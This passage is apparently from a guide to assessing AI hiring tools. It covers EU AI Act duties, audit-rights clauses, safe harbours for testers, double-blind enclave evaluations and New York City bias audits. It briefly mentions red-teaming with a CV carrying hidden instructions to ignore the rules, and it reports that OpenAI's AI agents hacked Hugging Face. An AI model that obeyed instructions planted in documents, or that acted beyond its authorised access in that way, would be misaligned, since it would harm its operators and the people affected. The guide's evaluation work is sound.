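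The employer asks for a study of the current version, and the vendor admits that it has not done one. The vendor also says it cannot explain how the model learned to treat career breaks, because another company trained it, but it agrees to ask that developer. The developer's support desk replies with a link to the model card, which reports results in mathematics, programming and general knowledge but nothing about CVs. The vendor's subscription does not entitle it to anything more, and the employer cannot take the request further because it has no agreement with the developer.

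From three weeks of emails, the employer has still learned which version it would be buying, when the model changed, and that nobody has tested the current product for the suspected fault. It also needs the training data less than it first thought, because test queries with added career breaks would reveal a penalty whether the model or the vendor's instructions caused it.

### What European law requires

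The EU AI Act will turn some of these requests into legal duties. It treats hiring tools as high-risk, but a delay to the high-risk rules, proposed by the European Commission in November 2025, became law in July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) cites late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons compliance had become harder than expected.

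The Act calls the company that puts a system on the market its provider, which for the CV ranker would normally be the vendor.

| Who must supply it | Who receives it | What it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk hiring tool | Deployer | Instructions for use, including purpose, tested accuracy, known risks and human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
| Provider of a high-risk hiring tool | Authorities and official assessment bodies | Full technical documentation | 2 December 2027 |
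| Developer of a general-purpose model | Companies that build it into their own systems | Capabilities, limits, architecture, and the type and origin of training data | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| Supplier of a model or component used in a high-risk hiring tool | Provider of the tool | Information and technical access set out in a written agreement | 2 December 2027 |

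Article 13 of the Act, which governs the instructions for use, covers much of the employer's list. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe how the system performs for particular groups of people and give relevant information about its training and test data. A vendor could argue that "where appropriate" allows it to omit some of these details. The article does not require the vendor to provide earlier audit reports, an incident history or a list of subcontractors, so the employer will still have to ask for those.

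Only the duty on model developers, in Article 53, is already in force, and its enforcement began in August 2026. It entitles the vendor to facts that several developers do not publish, including the model's architecture and size. The employer has no such right, but it can ask whether the vendor has obtained and read this documentation. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. A vendor that uses an exempt model may receive no documentation, but it can examine the model's weights itself.

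The 2026 amendments strengthened the duties companies owe each other. According to the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), authorities will be able to fine a supplier or provider that fails to make the written agreement described in the table. The amendments also cover buyers that turn an ordinary product into a high-risk one, for instance by setting up a general document-sorting tool to rank applicants. The buyer then becomes the provider, and the original vendor must give it adequate technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and failures, and allow targeted access for testing. The vendor has none of these duties if it has clearly stated that customers must not change the product into a high-risk system, so an employer should check for that statement before adapting a product.

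The largest gap is that the high-risk rules will not cover a hiring tool that was on the market before 2 December 2027 unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. A private employer that buys a CV ranker next year may therefore never have a legal right to its instructions for use, and should ask the vendor for them anyway.

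The format of the documents is also unsettled. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published their first standard for the Act, on quality management, in October 2026, and are still working on the rest. Until they finish, two vendors acting in good faith can send technical documentation that is hard to compare.

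### The vendors' case for holding back

Vendors have sensible reasons for disclosing little. Kuehnert and colleagues found that legal risk, competition and worry about how readers would interpret the answers all discouraged disclosure. If a vendor reports that its ranker is 90 per cent accurate and a customer gets 80, the customer may sue. If it reports a weakness that every similar product shares, it may lose the sale to a competitor that didn't report it. Both vendors and officials in the interviews accepted that many public bodies lack the expertise to understand detailed technical answers.

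Disclosure can also do harm. An applicant who read the scoring instructions could write a CV to match them, and a list of unfixed faults would help an attacker. Producing the documentation also takes staff time, which is a problem for small vendors. Three of the nine vendor representatives came from firms with ten or fewer people, and a validation study that is routine for a large company could occupy such a firm for a month.

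These are mostly arguments against publication. They are much weaker when one buyer's assessor asks to read a document in confidence, and they hardly apply to a version number or the date of the last update. Davis and colleagues point out that auditors of medical devices and corporate IT systems routinely get full access, even though those industries also have trade secrets. IBM's score of 95 suggests that a company can disclose a lot and stay in business, although IBM can afford more lawyers than a start-up can.

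Openness may also help a vendor sell. One vendor told Kuehnert and colleagues that in state and local government, "the more you share", the better the opportunity. But openness helps only if customers favor vendors that share more. If a vendor leaves half the questions blank and still wins the contract, it learns that it didn't need to answer them.

### Recording a gap so that it counts

A missing document is easy to forget once the purchase has gathered momentum. The employer should record each gap with the date of the request, the vendor's reply, the question that remains open and the consequence for the purchase. It should also name the manager who accepts the risk if the purchase goes ahead. For the CV ranker, part of the record might look like this:

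| Missing item | Reason | What remains unknown | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of the current version on career breaks | Nobody has done one | Whether a break lowers the score | No signature until an assessor has run the test |
| Scoring instructions | Vendor says they are confidential | Why scores differ | Assessor reads them in confidence, or the employer does not use automatic rejection |
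| Details of the model's training data | Developer will not supply them | What the model learned about applicants | Accept if the outcome tests are satisfactory; repeat them when the model changes |

The employer should decide the consequences of each score before the vendors reply, and should avoid averaging the scores into a single mark. Suppose it uses the three-point scale from Kuehnert and colleagues, and a vendor gets 3 for intended purpose, 3 for known limits, 1 for test results and 1 for training data. The average of 2 looks like a partial pass, even though the employer has no evidence that the product works. Vendors in the FactSheet study did best at describing their product's purpose, the easiest subject to write about, so an average would make many of them look better than they should. Setting a minimum score for each essential document avoids this. For example, the employer might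 decide that a product scoring 1 for test results may sort applications but not reject anyone.

Two people should score the replies separately and compare their scores, as the researchers did, because a fluent answer can seem more informative than it is. If they disagree about whether the vendor has answered a question, the employer can return the question and ask for the specific number, date or file that is missing.

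## Negotiating access to the system and its data

The vendor can close some gaps in that record only by giving an assessor access to the product. Each of the vendor's likely objections has a workable answer, but most of these answers make the assessment slower or narrower. The employer should understand how an answer would affect the assessment before accepting it.

### What the vendor will object to

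A vendor's first objection will probably be that access would expose trade secrets. The usual answer is a non-disclosure agreement, in which the assessor promises to keep what it sees confidential and use it only for the assessment. A badly drafted agreement can stop the assessor from telling the employer what it found. Suppose the assessor finds that the CV ranker's scoring instructions deduct points for career breaks. The employer needs to know about the deduction, but not the exact wording. The agreement should therefore protect the vendor's text and code, but let the assessor describe their effects to the employer and answer a regulator or a court.

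If the vendor wants more than a promise, it can offer a supervised reading room, where the assessor reads files on the vendor's own machine and takes no copies. This is slow, the assessor cannot run its own software on the files, and the vendor can see which ones it opened. The agreed scope can also leave out an important question. In August 2026 three outside reviewers published an account of how OpenAI's AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The reviewers had spent six days on OpenAI's premises, but according to a digest by MINT Research, the agreed scope excluded how the agents' behaviour arose in training.

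Protecting personal data is a stronger objection, because the vendor holds applicants' records on behalf of its customers. The employer can often avoid this problem by supplying its own applicants' records. If the assessor needs more, the vendor can pseudonymise other records by replacing names with codes and keeping the key. A job history may still identify someone, and replacing the names also removes evidence of whether they affect the ranking.

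The vendor might instead offer totals pooled from many customers, which can hide the problem the employer is looking for. Suppose ten employers each screen 1,000 men and 1,000 women and pass 400 of the men. Nine of them pass 380 women and the tenth passes 200. The pooled pass rates are 40 per cent for men and 36.2 per cent for women, an impact ratio of about 0.91, but the tenth employer's ratio is 0.50.

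A vendor worried about security can provide a test account on a separate copy of the product, filled with invented applicants. But the copy may run a different version or lack the employer's settings. The assessor can check by sending the same 50 harmless CVs through the test account and the employer's live account. If the scores differ more between the two accounts than they do when the assessor repeats the CVs on one account, the test copy is a poor substitute for the live product.

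The vendor may also fear that a bad finding will end up in a lawsuit. The parties can restrict who receives the report and give the vendor ten days to correct factual errors before the assessor finishes it. Restricting the report means that other buyers learn nothing from it and the assessor cannot show it to future clients. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people, and secret reports are one obvious way that could happen. The employer also cannot promise complete secrecy, because a confidentiality term does not override a court order to produce the report.

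The vendor's last objection is that assessments take too much staff time, which is a reasonable concern. If 200 customers each want 20 hours of an engineer's time a year, the vendor has to find 4,000 hours, which is more than two full-time jobs. The employer can offer to cap the hours and pay for any extra. The assessor then has to plan its questions carefully, and may run out of hours before it can follow up on an answer. Customers can use the vendor's time more efficiently by sharing an assessment through a trade association.

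### Asking before signature

All of these arrangements are easier to get before the employer signs. Suppose the ranker costs $40,000 a year and two competitors sell something similar. If the vendor refuses access then, it risks losing the sale. A year later, the employer has connected the ranker to its other systems and trained its recruiters, and replacing it would cost $60,000. The vendor can guess that the employer won't spend that much just to read a page of scoring instructions.

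Signing also commits the employer to the vendor's standard terms, which may forbid customers to test the product or publish the results. An employer that accepts such a term then needs the vendor's permission for testing or publication that it could have made a condition of the purchase. The next good opportunity to negotiate is at renewal, particularly if the employer plans to buy more licences.

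A vendor may refuse to make any changes to its contract for a small customer. The customer can still ask for a one-page side letter that permits a single assessment, or have the assessor work during the free trial. The trial may have its own terms, which the customer should also read.

### What an audit-rights clause must settle

An audit-rights clause is a contract term that lets the buyer, or a firm it names, inspect the vendor's system or records. A sentence such as "the customer may audit the service on reasonable notice" sounds generous, but it leaves the vendor free to dispute nearly everything later. For the CV ranker, a usable clause might settle these points:

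| Point | What the clause could say | Dispute it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Who may inspect | The employer or any firm it names that signs the confidentiality terms; the vendor may object only to a competitor | The vendor rejects every firm the employer proposes |
| Version | The version that scores this employer's applicants, with the employer's settings | The assessor receives a demonstration copy |
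| Data | Raw scores, scoring instructions, change log and this employer's logs, as files the assessor can analyse | The vendor sends screenshots or averages |
| Notice | 20 business days for a yearly assessment; five after a serious complaint or a change of model | The vendor delays until the fault has gone |
| Cost | The employer pays the assessor; the vendor supplies 20 staff hours free and more at a stated rate | The vendor sends a prohibitive bill |
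| Publication | The employer may give the report to regulators, courts, insurers and affected applicants, and may publish a summary | The employer has a report it cannot use |
| Duty to fix | The vendor repairs a serious fault within 30 days and permits a retest, or the employer may leave with a refund | The vendor thanks the assessor and does nothing |
| Subcontractors | The vendor obtains matching rights from its suppliers and names any that refuse | The vendor says the fault is in somebody else's component |

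The numbers are only examples, but the clause needs specific numbers. It should also define a serious fault, for example as an impact ratio below 0.80 across at least 500 applicants in each group, or any method by which one applicant can read another's file. Without a definition, the two sides will argue about whether a fault is serious once one has been found.

A vendor can change the ranker's model during the contract, so the clause on versions should require the vendor to give notice of a change and, if possible, keep the old version running long enough for the assessor to compare the two. Sometimes the vendor can't keep it running because the model's developer has withdrawn it, so the employer should store every applicant's score and record which version produced it.

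Buyers can start from existing contract clauses. In 2021 the European Commission published standard clauses for contracts between a company and a supplier that processes personal data for it. They let the company audit the supplier itself or appoint an independent auditor, at reasonable intervals or when there are signs of non-compliance. The audit can include a visit to the supplier's premises. An employer could use these clauses to check, for example, how long a vendor keeps CVs. The clauses do not settle who pays for the audit or what the vendor must do about an unfair ranking, so the employer would have to add most of the terms in the table above.

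Since January 2025, EU rules have required that when technology supports a financial firm's critical functions, the contract gives the firm, or a third party it appoints, unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. A CV ranker would rarely count as supporting a critical function. But a vendor that sells other software to banks may already have accepted such a clause, and the employer can ask why its own rights should be weaker.

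The terms in the subcontractor row are the hardest to enforce, because a vendor cannot grant rights over a model it only rents. However, according to the law firm Freshfields, companies that build on a model can request additional information from developers that signed the EU's code of practice. They must explain why they need it to understand the model or meet their own legal duties, and the developer normally has 14 days to reply. The clause should at least oblige the vendor to make this request for the employer and pass on what it is allowed to share.

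### When terms of service forbid testing

An audit-rights clause binds only the vendor. If the ranker uses another company's language model, that developer's rules also apply to the test. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, covers both its direct customers and the end users of products that integrate its Claude models. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn users or slow, limit, suspend or end their access.

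Most fairness tests look like ordinary use, because the assessor is uploading CVs to a CV ranker, but red-teaming can look like a real attack. If a hired tester uploads a CV with hidden instructions to ignore the rules, monitoring software can't easily tell it from an attacker's.

A suspension halfway through can ruin an assessment. If the assessor has scored 500 original CVs but only 200 of the altered copies, it cannot finish the comparison or repeat a surprising result to check whether it was chance. If the assessor was using the employer's live account, the recruiters lose access to the ranker too. If the developer suspends the vendor, all of the vendor's other customers also lose the ranker.

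Losing one account can also cut a tester off from unrelated services. In late November 2026, developers protested after Google suspended someone's entire account in a dispute over Antigravity, its AI coding tool. *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Google then changed the tool's terms so that a violation costs the user only Antigravity. That protects the user's email, but a tester who breaks the rules can still lose access to the tool being tested. An assessor should use accounts that hold nothing else it needs.

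Even careful assessors can struggle to find out what a developer permits. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2024) found that developers' documentation often claimed to support independent research without stating when testing would break the usage policy. The terms let developers close researchers' accounts without giving a reason or hearing an appeal, and take legal action. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, told users that if they knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

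The employer can remove much of this risk by getting a letter of permission from the vendor and, through the vendor, one from the developer. Each letter should list the accounts, dates and kinds of test it covers, and name a person at the company who can restore access quickly. If the developer does not answer, the assessor can still test the vendor's code and the employer's settings, and the report should list the attacks the assessor left out.

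### Safe harbours

Researchers whom nobody has hired have no contract to rely on, so Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers offer them a safe harbour in two parts. The legal part is a promise not to sue people who test the developer's systems in good faith and follow its rules for reporting faults. The technical part is a promise not to suspend their accounts for that work. Because a malicious user could claim to be a researcher, the developer could let a trusted outside body, such as a university, vouch for people, or give suspended researchers an independent appeal.

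The technical part matters because companies can threaten researchers without taking legal action. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a Stanford HAI policy brief on the same work, reports that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection. Existing safe harbours covered security research but not other good-faith research, so they might have protected a tester who broke into the ranker's database but not one who showed that the ranker marked women down.

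In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs programmes in which organisations invite outsiders to look for faults, introduced a standard legal protection for researchers who test AI systems. According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, it covers tests of a model's behaviour, including unintended outputs and ways round its safety rules. Organisations that adopt it agree not to take legal action against researchers and, according to CyberScoop, to support them if third parties bring claims over authorised work. An organisation can adopt the older security version without the AI one. Adopters can display a banner on their HackerOne profile, so an employer should check the vendor's and the developer's profiles for the AI banner specifically.

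Anthropic, Google and OpenAI made a narrower commitment in Europe in 2025 by signing the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Meta declined to sign. Signatories agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find, provided the evaluators meet conditions such as not deliberately disrupting the service. The commitment covers the most capable general-purpose models, and a company that sells a CV ranker built on one of them does not take on the commitment by using the model.

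A promise not to punish testers does not by itself give them access to anything. The EU code also requires signatories to ensure that qualified independent evaluators get adequate access, information and time, as MINT Research notes, but this covers the developer's model and not the vendor's product. A vendor that adopts HackerOne's terms can still refuse to show testers its scoring instructions or to raise their query limit. It also cannot waive the developer's rights, so the developer can still suspend an account. For an assessor the employer has hired, a signed permission letter is more useful than either scheme. The safe harbours mainly help the employer by making it more likely that testers it has not hired will find and report faults.

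### Testing Gemini without showing Google the questions

Assessors also need to keep their test questions confidential. Every query sent through an ordinary account shows the company part of the test, and the company could then correct only those answers or accidentally include the questions in a later model's training data. To prevent both, AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in the summer of 2026 without either side seeing the other's material. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, write that contracts and promises not to log queries had long kept outsiders' prompts confidential. Those safeguards still required the evaluator to trust Google.

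The method depends on a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the cloud company operating it cannot read the contents. Each chip uses a secret key, built in by the chip maker, to sign a fingerprint of the software the enclave is running, and changing the software changes the fingerprint. The cloud company could cheat only by colluding with the chip maker or finding a flaw in the system.

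An enclave normally protects one customer from the cloud company. A double-blind test also has to protect two customers from each other. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out the procedure in seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it, and the evaluator prepares its prompts and its own code.
2. One of them starts the enclave. This party can switch the enclave off but gets no other special power.
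3. Each party asks the enclave for its signed fingerprint and checks it against the software they agreed on.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange dummy versions of the model or the prompts to practise on.
5. Each uploads its real material in encrypted form, blacking out any secret parts of the code.
6. Each reviews the other's code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever party they chose beforehand.

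Step 6 involves approving code that is partly blacked out. The hidden parts may use only operations from an approved list, such as adding two sets of numbers, and none of these operations can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator can therefore be confident that the hidden code will not pass on the evaluator's prompts, even without being able to tell how the model works. PySyft, a program from the non-profit OpenMined, handles the uploads and approvals.

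AVERI took its prompts from the reserve of AILuminate, a safety test run by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had processed these prompts before, and they were designed to elicit help with weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other harms. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* contrasts these evaluations with a 2024 trial in which Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute used only public material, so neither risked exposing a secret.

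The pilot fell short of the design because Gemini's code depended on Google's own operations, and replacing them with public ones would have taken too much engineering. As a result, AVERI could not inspect all the code or restrict it to the approved list. Trask and colleagues report that AVERI knew this and accepted it. AVERI had to trust Google for that part of the code, although the method was meant to make such trust unnecessary.

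Google also ran the services that signed and verified the enclave's report, and outsiders could not fully rebuild the operating system to check its fingerprint. This weakness looks easier to fix. NCC Group's *Public Report*, on a security review that Google commissioned in 2025, describes the same platform working with Intel's separate verification service. The review found no major vulnerabilities.

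Other enclaves have had serious flaws. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 issues in a system that WhatsApp's owner, Meta, built to process messages privately. Eight of them might have let an attacker bypass the system's privacy protections. In one case, the system loaded some configuration files after taking the fingerprint, so a malicious insider could have added harmful code without changing the fingerprint. An assessor who is offered an enclave should ask who has tested its security.

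The pilot was also small, with a model that fitted on one Nvidia H100 chip. Trask and colleagues say larger models will need secure clusters of many machines. They put the computing overhead below 5 per cent, a figure from Nvidia's own measurements. The staff time spent on legal agreements and code review was a bigger burden, and vendors complain about the same burden in ordinary audits.

AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a score. Outsiders therefore know that the parties completed the test but not how safely Gemini answered. They also depend on the participants to tell them how well the method worked, since half of the technical report's 30 authors were Google staff. MINT Research records that it took no payment for the work.

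In the pilot, AVERI still only sent prompts and read answers, so the enclave made a black-box test more private but no deeper. An assessor could also use an enclave to run code that measures a model's internal activity and take away only the result, without the developer handing over the weights. An enclave could also address the objection about personal data. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*, describes a service that tests medical AI on patients' records while keeping both the records and the model's code hidden. A vendor and an employer could test a ranker on applicants' CVs in the same way.

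For one employer's CV ranker, the legal and engineering work would probably cost more than the rest of the assessment. A cheaper way to hide a test is to send the assessor's invented CVs through the employer's live account, mixed with real applications over several weeks. The vendor must agree to this beforehand, but it doesn't need to know the dates or which applicants are invented. The employer must remove the invented CVs before they affect anyone's place in the ranking, and the assessor should write new ones for the next test.

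## Auditing a hiring tool for bias

Since July 2023, New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* has forbidden employers to screen applicants with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish the results. The calculation is simple division, but getting the records and deciding whom to count are much harder.

### What the law requires, and of whom

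The law binds employers and employment agencies that use a tool to fill jobs or promote staff in the city, including fully remote jobs attached to a New York office. It places no duty on vendors, mainly because most are probably based outside the city's jurisdiction, according to Groves and colleagues. A vendor may commission an audit of its own tool and share the report with customers, but the employer is still responsible if no valid audit exists.

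The employer must have the tool audited and post a summary of the results on its careers page. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell applicants who live in the city that the tool will be used to assess them and which qualifications it will assess. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one.

A first violation costs up to $500, and each later one $500 to $1,500. Every day of use without a valid audit counts as a separate violation. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, but they add that the law doesn't specify whether violations accrue per tool, per applicant or per job posting.

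Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. If an audit finds that a tool selects women at half the rate of men, the law allows the employer to publish that figure and keep using the tool. Other discrimination laws still apply, and anyone thinking of suing can read the published results.

### Deciding whether the tool counts

The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, weighs it more heavily than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The tool must also use machine learning or a similar technique in which a computer at least partly chooses the inputs and their importance. Groves and colleagues note that this requirement excludes a formula whose weights a person set by hand, even if the weights are deliberately discriminatory.

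Suppose one employer lets its CV ranker remove everyone below a cut-off before a recruiter reads anything. The law covers that use. It does not cover a second employer that buys the same ranker but has recruiters read every CV and treats the score as one of four equally important factors. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision.

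One of the practitioners Groves and colleagues interviewed said the definition "creates huge loopholes". Interviewees who knew how the city drafted the law said AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken it.

### Calculating the ratios

The auditor needs each applicant's sex, race or ethnicity, and outcome or score. These data should come from real use of the tool. An auditor may pool records from several employers, but an employer that has already used the tool can rely on the pooled audit only if it contributed its own records. The rules set no minimum contribution and do not require the employers to be hiring for similar jobs. A warehouse company could therefore publish an audit based mostly on applicants to banks.

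If the tool selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio, as in the employer's own trial. Suppose the CV ranker screens 800 women and 800 men, and selects 260 of the women and 320 of the men.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 800 | 320 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Women | 800 | 260 | 32.5% | 0.81 |

The auditor repeats this for seven categories of race and ethnicity, and then for the 14 combinations of sex and race. The combinations matter because a tool can treat women as a whole and Black applicants as a whole fairly well while treating Black women badly.

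Some of these groups are tiny. In the city's worked example of 2,571 applicants, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for an impact ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rules let auditors omit the ratio for any group under 2 per cent of the data, provided they explain why and still report the group's size and selection rate. Omitting it here would remove the only ratio below 0.80 in the example. Such omissions are statistically reasonable, but they give the smallest groups the least protection from the audit.

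When a tool scores applicants without selecting any, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of its members who score above the median. The impact ratio compares these rates. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues) calls the median an unrealistic cut-off because employers set their own. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 40 applicants, and 30 of those are men, women get interviews at a third of the men's rate.

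Other tools fit neither formula. BNH.AI, which carried out some of the first audits, gave examples from its work in a 2023 article for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. One is a tool that sorts applicants into more than two categories without giving a numerical score. Suppose a tool labels 40 of 100 men "strong", 40 "possible" and 20 "weak", and labels 20 of 100 women "strong", 56 "possible" and 24 "weak". If the auditor counts both "strong" and "possible" as selected, the women's ratio is 0.95. If only "strong" counts, it is 0.50. The auditor should use the grouping that matches what recruiters do with the labels.

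The employer then publishes the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants, rates and ratios for each group, and the date it began using the tool. The employer must keep this summary online for at least six months after it last uses the tool.

### Applicants whose sex is unknown

Many applicants decline to state their sex or race. The city's rules require auditors to leave them out of the calculation and report their number. Suppose that besides the 1,600 applicants in the example, the ranker screened 400 whose sex is unknown and selected 80 of them. The employer would still publish a ratio of 0.81 and note that 400 applicants were left out, but the true ratio depends on how many of the 400, and of the 80 selected, were women.

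| Assumption about the 400 | Women's rate | Men's rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out, as the rules require | 32.5% | 40% | Women at 0.81 of the men's rate |
| Half of those selected and half of those rejected were women | 30% | 36% | Women at 0.83 of the men's rate |
| The 80 selected were men and the 320 rejected were women | 23.2% | 45.5% | Women at 0.51 of the men's rate |
| The 80 selected were women and the 320 rejected were men | 38.6% | 28.6% | Men at 0.74 of the women's rate |

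The last two rows are unlikely extremes, but a much smaller imbalance could also matter. If the 80 selected applicants were half women and half men, the women's ratio would fall below 0.80 once 181 of the 320 rejected applicants (about 57 per cent) were women.

Missing data can also make a tool look fairer than it is, even if nobody alters a record. According to the IAPP article, many organisations are more likely to have demographic information for people they interviewed or hired than for people they rejected, partly because of when they ask for it. Suppose a tool selects 400 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women, so the true ratio is 0.75. The employer knows the sex of everyone selected but of only half of those rejected. The auditor therefore counts 700 men, of whom the tool selected 57.1 per cent, and 650 women, of whom it selected 46.2 per cent, and the published ratio is 0.81.

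An employer can reduce this problem by asking every applicant the same voluntary questions at the start, and can also compare selection rates for people who answered and people who didn't. The ranker selected 20 per cent of the 400 unknowns in the example, compared with about 36 per cent of everyone else. A difference that large is a reason to distrust the published ratio.

### The four-fifths guideline

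Local Law 144 doesn't mention the four-fifths rule, but most of the auditors in the New York interviews said their clients cared about it. An employer may still be able to justify a practice with a ratio below 0.80, though it invites scrutiny. A ratio above 0.80 usually creates a presumption in the employer's favour, but it is not a complete defence.

The women's ratio of 0.81 in the example shows why. Their selection rate is 7.5 percentage points below the men's. With 800 people in each group, the standard error of that gap is about 2.4 points, so the gap is roughly three times its standard error and is unlikely to be chance. A rejected applicant's statistician would point this out, even though the ratio is above the line. With only 17 people in a group, a ratio of 0.79 is weak evidence of anything. Employers should therefore ask auditors to report statistical uncertainty along with the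 ratio, although the city doesn't require it.

The choice of comparison group causes another statistical problem. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that analysts traditionally decide which group to study before they look at the data. The city's formula compares every group with whichever one did best, and the auditor said this threw the test's statistical validity "out the window". With 14 combinations of sex and race, a small group will often come first partly by luck, which makes the others look worse than they should.

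### Getting records from vendors and employers

The law doesn't require vendors to cooperate, so the employer and its auditor have to persuade them. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the vendor was the only adversary, and that the firm had to be "kind of aggressive" to get the data. Two others said that non-disclosure agreements between employers and vendors had stopped them getting data they needed. An employer may have signed such an agreement years before anyone thought of an audit, so it should check for one when it negotiates audit rights. When vendors cooperated, auditors often used a database or programming interface that gave them only the relevant records.

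Sometimes no single company has all the data needed for an audit. The IAPP article describes cases where the vendor stored the tool's scores and only the employer had records of applicants' sex and race. Privacy rules or contracts can make it hard to combine the two. The employer should make sure both sets of records identify each applicant by the same number, because matching thousands of people by name is slow and error-prone.

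Employers can be reluctant too. One auditor found some clients "frugal" with data until the first results suggested a problem, and then they provided everything. Another compared the process to the stages of grief, starting with clients who insisted they must have sent the wrong file. Some clients argued that their tool could not be biased because they didn't collect applicants' sex or ethnicity, but a ranker that deducts points for career breaks can disadvantage women even without data on applicants' sex.

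Auditors said that people still guess missing demographic data, often by inferring race or sex from names, although the city forbids this. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women because about half the country's population is. If an auditor labelled applicants at random in that proportion, the two invented groups would have similar selection rates, and the ratio of those rates would be close to 1.00 however badly the tool treated women.

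Auditors also have a lot of freedom to choose which records to use. One told Groves and colleagues that a dishonest auditor could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but added that they would never do so themselves. The city asks for an explanation if an audit covers only certain dates or regions, but it doesn't prescribe which ones to cover. The IAPP article says that one, two or three years of data could all be reasonable.

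People who apply repeatedly raise a similar problem. If a woman applies for 30 posts and the tool rejects her every time, counting each application adds 30 rejected women to the data. Counting her once loses information, because the tool may have judged her against 30 different job descriptions. BNH.AI notes that including every application may skew the results, while removing some may look like cherry-picking. An auditor can calculate the ratio both ways and report any large difference. It also makes sense to agree beforehand on which dates and jobs to include and how to count repeat applicants.

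### Why a missing report does not prove a breach

Few employers have published audits. Five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for jobs. The students found 18 audit reports (about 5 per cent of employers) and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool (about 3 per cent).

Those figures don't show how many of the 95 per cent of employers broke the law. Some may not use an automated tool, or may have decided that their recruiters don't rely on one enough for the law to apply. An employer can also email its notice instead of posting it online, or put its report on a page that the students missed. Others may have broken the law, for example by using a covered tool while still looking for an auditor, or by completing an audit and keeping it private. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart. Wright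 and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the public can confirm that some employers comply but cannot confirm that the others don't.

Employers have a financial reason not to publish their audits. A published ratio of 0.60 could help a rejected applicant bring a discrimination claim, which could cost far more than the fines for not publishing. Groves and colleagues report that auditors' clients often began by asking whether an audit was a good use of resources. Employers that expect a good result have less to lose by publishing, so the published audits probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are on average.

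### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues searched for published audits from July 2023 until early November 2024 and found 116 in 44 reports from 31 organisations, some of them vendors. Only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit, although an industry report found that more than 98 per cent use applicant-tracking software. The law does not cover all of that software, so the gap does not measure violations.

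| Finding by Gerchick and colleagues | Share of the 116 audits |
|---|---|
| At least one impact ratio below 0.80 | 53% |
| At least one impact ratio above 1.00 | 54% |
| Race or sex missing for some applicants | 83% |
| No identifiable date on which the employer began using the tool | 86% |
| No identifiable job for which the employer used the tool | 62% |

Ratios above 1.00 should be impossible, because the city's formula divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. Most appeared because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. For example, an auditor might decide not to use a very small group as the comparison even though it had the highest rate.

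The finding that 53 per cent of audits had at least one ratio below 0.80 is compatible with that of Wright and colleagues, who found that 96 per cent of the 386 ratios in their smaller collection were above it. A full audit contains more than 20 ratios, and a single low one is enough to count it towards the 53 per cent. All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, where groups are often small. Some are probably chance results, but the published tables rarely give enough information to tell which.

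Gerchick and colleagues tested how much missing data could matter by recalculating each group's ratio as if every applicant whose sex or race was unknown belonged to that group. On that assumption, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.80. The assumption is deliberately extreme, since the same people cannot belong to every group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the known ones, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

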